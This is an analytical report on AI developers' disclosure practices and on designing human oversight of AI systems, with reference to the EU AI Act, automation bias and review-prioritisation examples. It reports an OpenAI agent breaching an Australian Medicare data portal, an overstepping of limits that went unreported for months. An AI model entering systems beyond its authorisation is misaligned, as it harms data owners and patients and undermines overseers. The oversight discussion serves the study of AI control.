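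In May, METR (2026) had also judged that the corresponding section of an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. Anyone reading the published text could in principle have raised some of these objections, but the August comparison required access to the private version.

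One company's reports cannot show how common such wording is. They also don't show that Anthropic is less candid than its rivals. METR could find the discrepancy only because Anthropic had shared both versions, and it could not find a similar one at a developer that keeps its estimates private.

### A breach that took months to report

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

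The two judgments are compatible, because even when a breach does little damage, the owner of a system needs to hear about it quickly to fix the vulnerability, look for other intruders and decide whether to warn patients. The Australian government did not know about the breach for about three months, so it could not respond in any of these ways and had no reason to investigate.

How much blame OpenAI deserves for the delay depends on when it found out about the breach, which outsiders cannot tell from the delay itself. If it found out in September and reported the breach the same week, it failed to monitor its agent, and better monitoring would shorten such delays. If it knew in June, it withheld the information, and only a reason to report promptly would shorten that kind of delay.

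The case also doesn't show how often such delays occur. Outsiders can count only the incidents that somebody eventually disclosed. These will make disclosure look more reliable than it is if developers never report some breaches, and less reliable than it is if journalists mostly cover the worst delays. A useful estimate would require a list of incidents compiled independently of companies' decisions to disclose them, for example from the logs of the systems that agents entered.

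### What makes people trust an AI company

Developers might disclose more if customers rewarded them for it. In February 2024, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho asked 600 people in Singapore to rate imaginary companies, to find out what earns the public's trust (*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, 2025). Each description had five statements, each in a negative, neutral or positive version. Participants rated 40 descriptions, the first 13 for practice. The table shows how much the neutral and positive versions raised the rating, compared with the negative one. A company with five negative statements would have scored about 2.9.

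| Statement about the company | Neutral version | Positive version |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how its technology works | +0.87 (selectively) | +1.82 (fully) |
| Considers benefits to society and customers' feedback | +0.69 (benefits only) | +1.52 (both) |
| Follows outside standards | +0.47 (national) | +0.62 (international) |
| Trains on better data | +0.43 (large public dataset) | +0.02 (small purpose-built one; not significant) |
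| Technology works in complex environments | +0.12 (some) | +0.14 (many) |

A promise of full explanations raised trust thirteen times as much as technology that could handle many complex environments. Yet participants read only that the company provided an explanation and never saw one. Prissé and colleagues note that nothing suggested participants would have understood it. A real company could make the same claim almost for free, and a claim of selective explanations would raise trust nearly half as much.

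People may still care whether AI works, despite this result. Even the least reliable technology in the experiment could "perform its tasks in standard environments", and the researchers suspect that participants assumed this was good enough for their needs. None of the statements gave an error rate. In a market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people who were given accuracy scores for AI systems used the scores to avoid bad systems. A vignette that compared one wrong answer in twenty with one in five might have produced a much larger effect.

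Participants also had nothing to lose by trusting the wrong company. They received a fixed payment and gave ratings, so the experiment measured an attitude rather than reliance. All of them came from one country, most of them through recruitment groups on a messaging app, and the experiment took place when people had much less experience with AI than they do now.

Still, the information that affected trust most would have been of little use to the clerk. A list of the kinds of file on which the system fails could help her check drafts. Knowing that the developer "provides full explanations" would not help her do that, and neither would even a full account of how a language model works. If customers reward the general promise as much as the list, a developer has little commercial reason to produce the list, especially when it makes the product look worse.

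### What to publish and whom to tell

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is easy to accept for a working method of attack. The second goes beyond protecting profits, because a company that had to give away every discovery would have less reason to pay for research, including safety tests. Developers might also stop giving outsiders access if those outsiders had to publish all they saw, much as the drug company in Dranove and Jin's example limits its studies of side effects.

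Anthropic's concern about accelerating its rivals is partly about safety. If fast progress is dangerous, publishing evidence of what speeds it up could increase the danger. But a company that cared only about its lead would make the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which motive is behind them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She works at METR but wrote the essay in her own name. She argues that competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about one another's safety practices mainly from what each makes public. Publication also brings in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than AI companies' employees from moving faster. Anthropic, however, worries about what competitors could learn from published information.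 Whether publication does more good than harm depends on the kind of evidence, because rivals may become safer by reading about a monitoring technique but faster by reading about a research technique.

Cotra's third argument concerns the assessors. Suppose half of developers' safety claims are true. A careful assessor confirms 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so a confirmed claim has a 90% chance of being true. A second assessor, who is anxious to be invited back, confirms 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, so a claim this assessor confirms has only a 60% chance of being true. If both publish only their verdicts, the public can't tell which assessor is the careful one.

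A trusted assessor can therefore narrow the information gap without full publication, but outsiders need some way to see that it is trustworthy. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment, which avoids the conflict of interest of a rating agency paid by its clients, but it still needs Anthropic's permission for access. METR's criticism of the February and August reports is better evidence of independence, since an assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have criticised them. Its estimate of the speed-up is weaker evidence, because news of rapid progress can make a company look good as well as alarm its critics.

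Some of the most useful information raises few of these difficulties. Publishing an error rate on back payments would hardly help a rival train a better model, and OpenAI could have told the Australian government about the breach without making public how the agent got in. The case for secrecy is strongest for training methods and research techniques, which few users could act on. The hardest decisions concern evidence such as METR's, because legislators may need it to decide how to respond to rapid progress, but rivals could use it to speed up their own work.

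Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly provide for private disclosure to selected recipients, and argues that this cannot replace public transparency. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands, which would still leave a gap between evaluators and everyone else.

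Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted report by the evaluator METR. Pip White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf a week later. White repeated that the information could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that a reason not to publish the material was no reason to keep it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for the report by 11 December. Anthropic's reason still has some force, because every additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, but it is much weaker against sharing the report with a few legislators than against publishing it.

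## Oversight rules and designs that allow for limited attention

A law can require a developer to tell the benefits office where its system fails, but the clerk still needs time to apply that information. The European Union's AI Act is more specific about the information than about the time to use it. For high-risk systems, it divides responsibility between the provider (a developer that puts a system on the market) and the deployer (here, the benefits office).

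### What providers and deployers have to do

Article 13 requires providers to design their systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" (activemind.legal, *Article 13*). Complete instructions can still be too long to read, like the sixty-page report that the clerk had no time to read.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to supply a system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

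The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation stops them from copying each other's answers, but each may still leave the checking to the other, as reviewers can in Aghion and Tirole's model.

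The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A further clause, reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. None of these clauses specifies how long a review should take. A claimant might argue that a clerk with four minutes per file lacks the necessary support, and the deployer might answer that setting quotas is part of organising its resources.

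These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards as one reason.

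The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If the clerk's system counts as high-risk and her office already uses it, the family with the back payment may therefore wait until 2030 for these protections.

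The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies to providers and deployers. They used to have to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but now they have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy.

### Awareness without time

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, although overseers may also suffer from confirmation bias or algorithm aversion. Leaving out algorithm aversion matters because overseers also overrule good advice, as the recruiters did.

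Their main objection is that the provider must make awareness possible, but the bias arises in the deployer's office, where the provider doesn't control the workload. They also doubt that anyone could enforce the duty. To prove that a reviewer deferred too much to an AI, a court would have to know what she should have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

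Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much, even if providers manage it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who knew that their AI might lead them to discriminate followed it as closely as others followed a fair one. Understanding the bias also wouldn't give the clerk more than four minutes per file.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. According to Sterz and colleagues' summary, it found too little evidence that people can do the supervising that such policies expect of them. If they can't, oversight may legitimise a flawed system. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on oversight as a safeguard.

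The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) warns against using human oversight to justify a defective system. In response to the critics, the EDPS says organisations should give reviewers enough time and information, and let them override the system without fear of the consequences. It adds that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions by itself.

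Two of its cases resemble the clerk's. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without proper review because managers had set volume targets. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the advisers and employees had formal authority but little real authority. Several things went wrong at once in both cases, so we can't tell from them how much extra time alone would have helped.

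The guidance offers no legal interpretation and does not specify how many minutes are enough. An office that cannot check every draft properly has to decide which drafts to check.

### Fifty checks for a thousand drafts

Suppose the system drafts 1,000 decisions a day and the clerk needs eight minutes to check each one properly. The clerk can check 50 of them in six hours and forty minutes. The drafts are of three kinds.

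| Kind of draft | Number | Chance of error | Harm per error | Expected harm per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine renewals | 850 | 2% | $100 | $2 |
| Mismatched addresses | 100 | 30% | $50 | $15 |
| Refusals involving back payments | 50 | 20% | $1,000 | $200 |

The last column is the chance of an error times the harm it would do. In total, the drafts contain 57 errors on average, which would do $13,200 of harm. If a check finds every error, the results depend on how she chooses her 50 drafts.

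| How she chooses | Errors caught | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | $660 |
| Highest chance of error | 15 | $750 |
| Highest chance of error × harm | 10 | $10,000 |

Ranking by the chance of error sends her to the mismatched addresses, where she catches many errors that matter little. A manager who counted errors caught would prefer this to the third method, which prevents thirteen times as much harm. (If some checks took longer than others, she should rank drafts by expected harm per minute of checking.)

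The third method needs a good estimate of each draft's chance of being wrong. Suppose the estimates come from the system's own confidence scores, which are accurate except for back payments, where they put the chance of an error at 0.5% instead of the true 20%. The expected harm of a back-payment draft then appears to be $5, less than the $15 for a mismatched address. She skips all 50 back-payment drafts and prevents $750 of harm, hardly more than with random checks, instead of $10,000. If the scores also put the chance of an error in routine renewals at 20%, she would spend the day on those and prevent $100 of harm, much less than with random checks.

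An overall test of the confidence scores could easily miss the first of these faults, because across all 1,000 drafts the system's average confidence would be 95.3% and its accuracy 94.3%. The office therefore has to test the scores separately for each kind of file. If it checked ten drafts at random each day, it would find a wrong back-payment draft about once in ten days. If it checked ten back-payment files instead, it would find an average of two a day, but someone would first have to suspect that back payments were a problem.

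Some experimental evidence supports sending only doubtful cases to people. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a system proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead with it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Restricting the choice this way made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Ranking might also help reviewers notice errors. It raises the share of wrong drafts the clerk sees from about 6% to 20%, and the radiologists who read mammograms missed fewer cancers when cancers were common. However, the clerk might also raise more false alarms.

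The 950 unread drafts also raise a legal problem, because EU data protection law limits decisions made solely by automated means. Having the clerk click "approve" on all of them would be a poor solution, since the EDPS considers a decision effectively automated when a person accepts it mainly because it came from the system.

### Overseers who graded the tests again

People may also be reluctant to leave most of the work unread. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 computer science students and psychologists with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the marks. Participants received 82 answers on paper, with the AI's points and a sample solution, and had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer.

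Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they could not finish, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. One blamed the layout of the answers for bringing back old grading habits. Another pointed out that it was hard to oversee a system they knew so little about. Someone who does not know where an AI goes wrong has no obvious place to look, so the graders may have regraded everything as much because they lacked information as out of habit.

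Afterwards, participants agreed that they should check only some of the tests but had different ideas about which. They suggested answers with full marks or none, students the AI had narrowly failed, and the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. One participant who looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away, while another who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed had a better experience. Reviewers who choose what to check may focus on the corrections they like making rather than on the errors that do the most harm.

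The four groups then designed interfaces on paper, all with some way to sort or group the answers. One participant wanted to start where the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, so that nobody would feel obliged to judge them all. These ideas are useful, but they come from a small group of people who did not try the interfaces out. Sorting by confidence would fail in the same way as the clerk's queue if the AI was confident in its worst marks.

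### Pauses, batches and automated checks

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues list many other ways to support overseers of AI agents. They draw on earlier research and add some new proposals but don't test any of them, so the evidence is much stronger for some measures than for others.

Researchers have tested deliberate delay. In the experiment with pictures of meals, the forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not improve overall results. Delay also uses up the time it is meant to protect. A 30-second pause on each of 1,000 drafts would take more than eight hours, but pausing only on the 50 selected drafts would take 25 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues similarly reserve questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" for moments when the stakes are high.

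Asking for fewer, larger approvals reduces the interruptions and repetition that wear reviewers down. The agent finishes a logical unit of work, then shows the user all the changes together so she can see how they relate, which she could not do from separate requests. The evidence for this approach is indirect. Users reject Claude Code's plans at a high rate, but that rate does not show how closely they read them. Batching also suits only work that the user can undo. Mitchell and colleagues would require explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential step.

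An automated first review saves people from looking for problems that a machine can find. The evidence for this approach is comparatively strong, since Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. A simpler rule might be enough for the clerk. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared, which could flag many of the miscounted back payments.

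False alarms limit what a first review can do. Suppose the rule catches nine of the ten wrong back-payment drafts but also flags 5% of the other 990 drafts. The clerk would receive about 59 alerts, more than she can check, and about 50 would be false. A rule also finds only the kinds of error that people anticipated, and an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the system it reviews.

### Planted errors, breaks and rotation

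A reviewer who has stopped paying attention is unlikely to notice, so asking her to stay aware of automation bias may fail just when she needs that awareness. Mitchell and colleagues point out that planted errors, breaks and rotation don't depend on her judgment, so they still work when it has slipped.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers who miss seeded errors could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The case for using seeded errors to measure oversight is stronger than the case for using them to improve it, because planted targets in the breast screening simulation made people more suspicious but no better at telling targets from non-targets.

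A small number of planted errors is also a poor basis for judging one person. Suppose an office retrains anyone who catches fewer than seven of ten planted errors. By chance, about one in eight reviewers with a true catch rate of 80% would have to retrain, while about one in six with a true rate of 50% would pass. Results for a whole team are more reliable.

Offices could instead track how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the AI. Mitchell and colleagues add a new measure, whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, since a clerk might disagree less often because the drafts have improved or because she has become less attentive. Planted errors can help distinguish the two, because she should catch fewer of them only if she has become less attentive. All this monitoring is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues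 acknowledge. Reviewers who know what their manager measures may also learn to satisfy the measure, like the participants who copied the AI's answer to collect a bonus.

Breaks, shifts and workload caps address tiredness and lack of time. Most of the evidence for them comes from research into other kinds of monitoring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching. Evidence on AI oversight is thinner. Anthropic's testers had a lower catch rate late in their sessions, but tiredness may not have been the cause. An office could find a suitable cap by planting the same errors at different workloads and comparing catch rates.

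Mitchell and colleagues propose a second use for rotation, in which reviewers alternate between work with AI and the same work without it to preserve the skills they need to recognise a bad draft. An hour a day of deciding claims from scratch would reduce the clerk's fifty checks by seven or eight. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how fast unused skills fade.

### Someone to look across the files

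All these measures concern the person who sees one output at a time and can correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields, calls this person's work real-time oversight and adds two more layers. Systemic oversight means reviewing results over days or weeks to retrain the system or change how people use it. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts.

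A colleague with the results of several hundred checks could discover that 20% of back-payment refusals are wrong, which the clerk cannot see from a single file. The colleague could then tell the developer, change the ranking or stop using the system for those files. This would help the families more than another warning about automation bias, and would require less of the clerk's attention. But it works only if the clerk records why she changed a draft and someone has time to read her reasons.

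For each layer, the framework's questions are whether overseers have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly and can intervene. The researchers turned these questions into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the completed template showed that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The exercise showed that the template can expose gaps in a plan. It did not show that organisations using the template prevent more harm, although preventing harm is the framework's own standard for effective oversight.

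According to the framework, real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems, such as those with many interacting AI agents. Developers and deployers would then have to restrict in advance what the agents can do.
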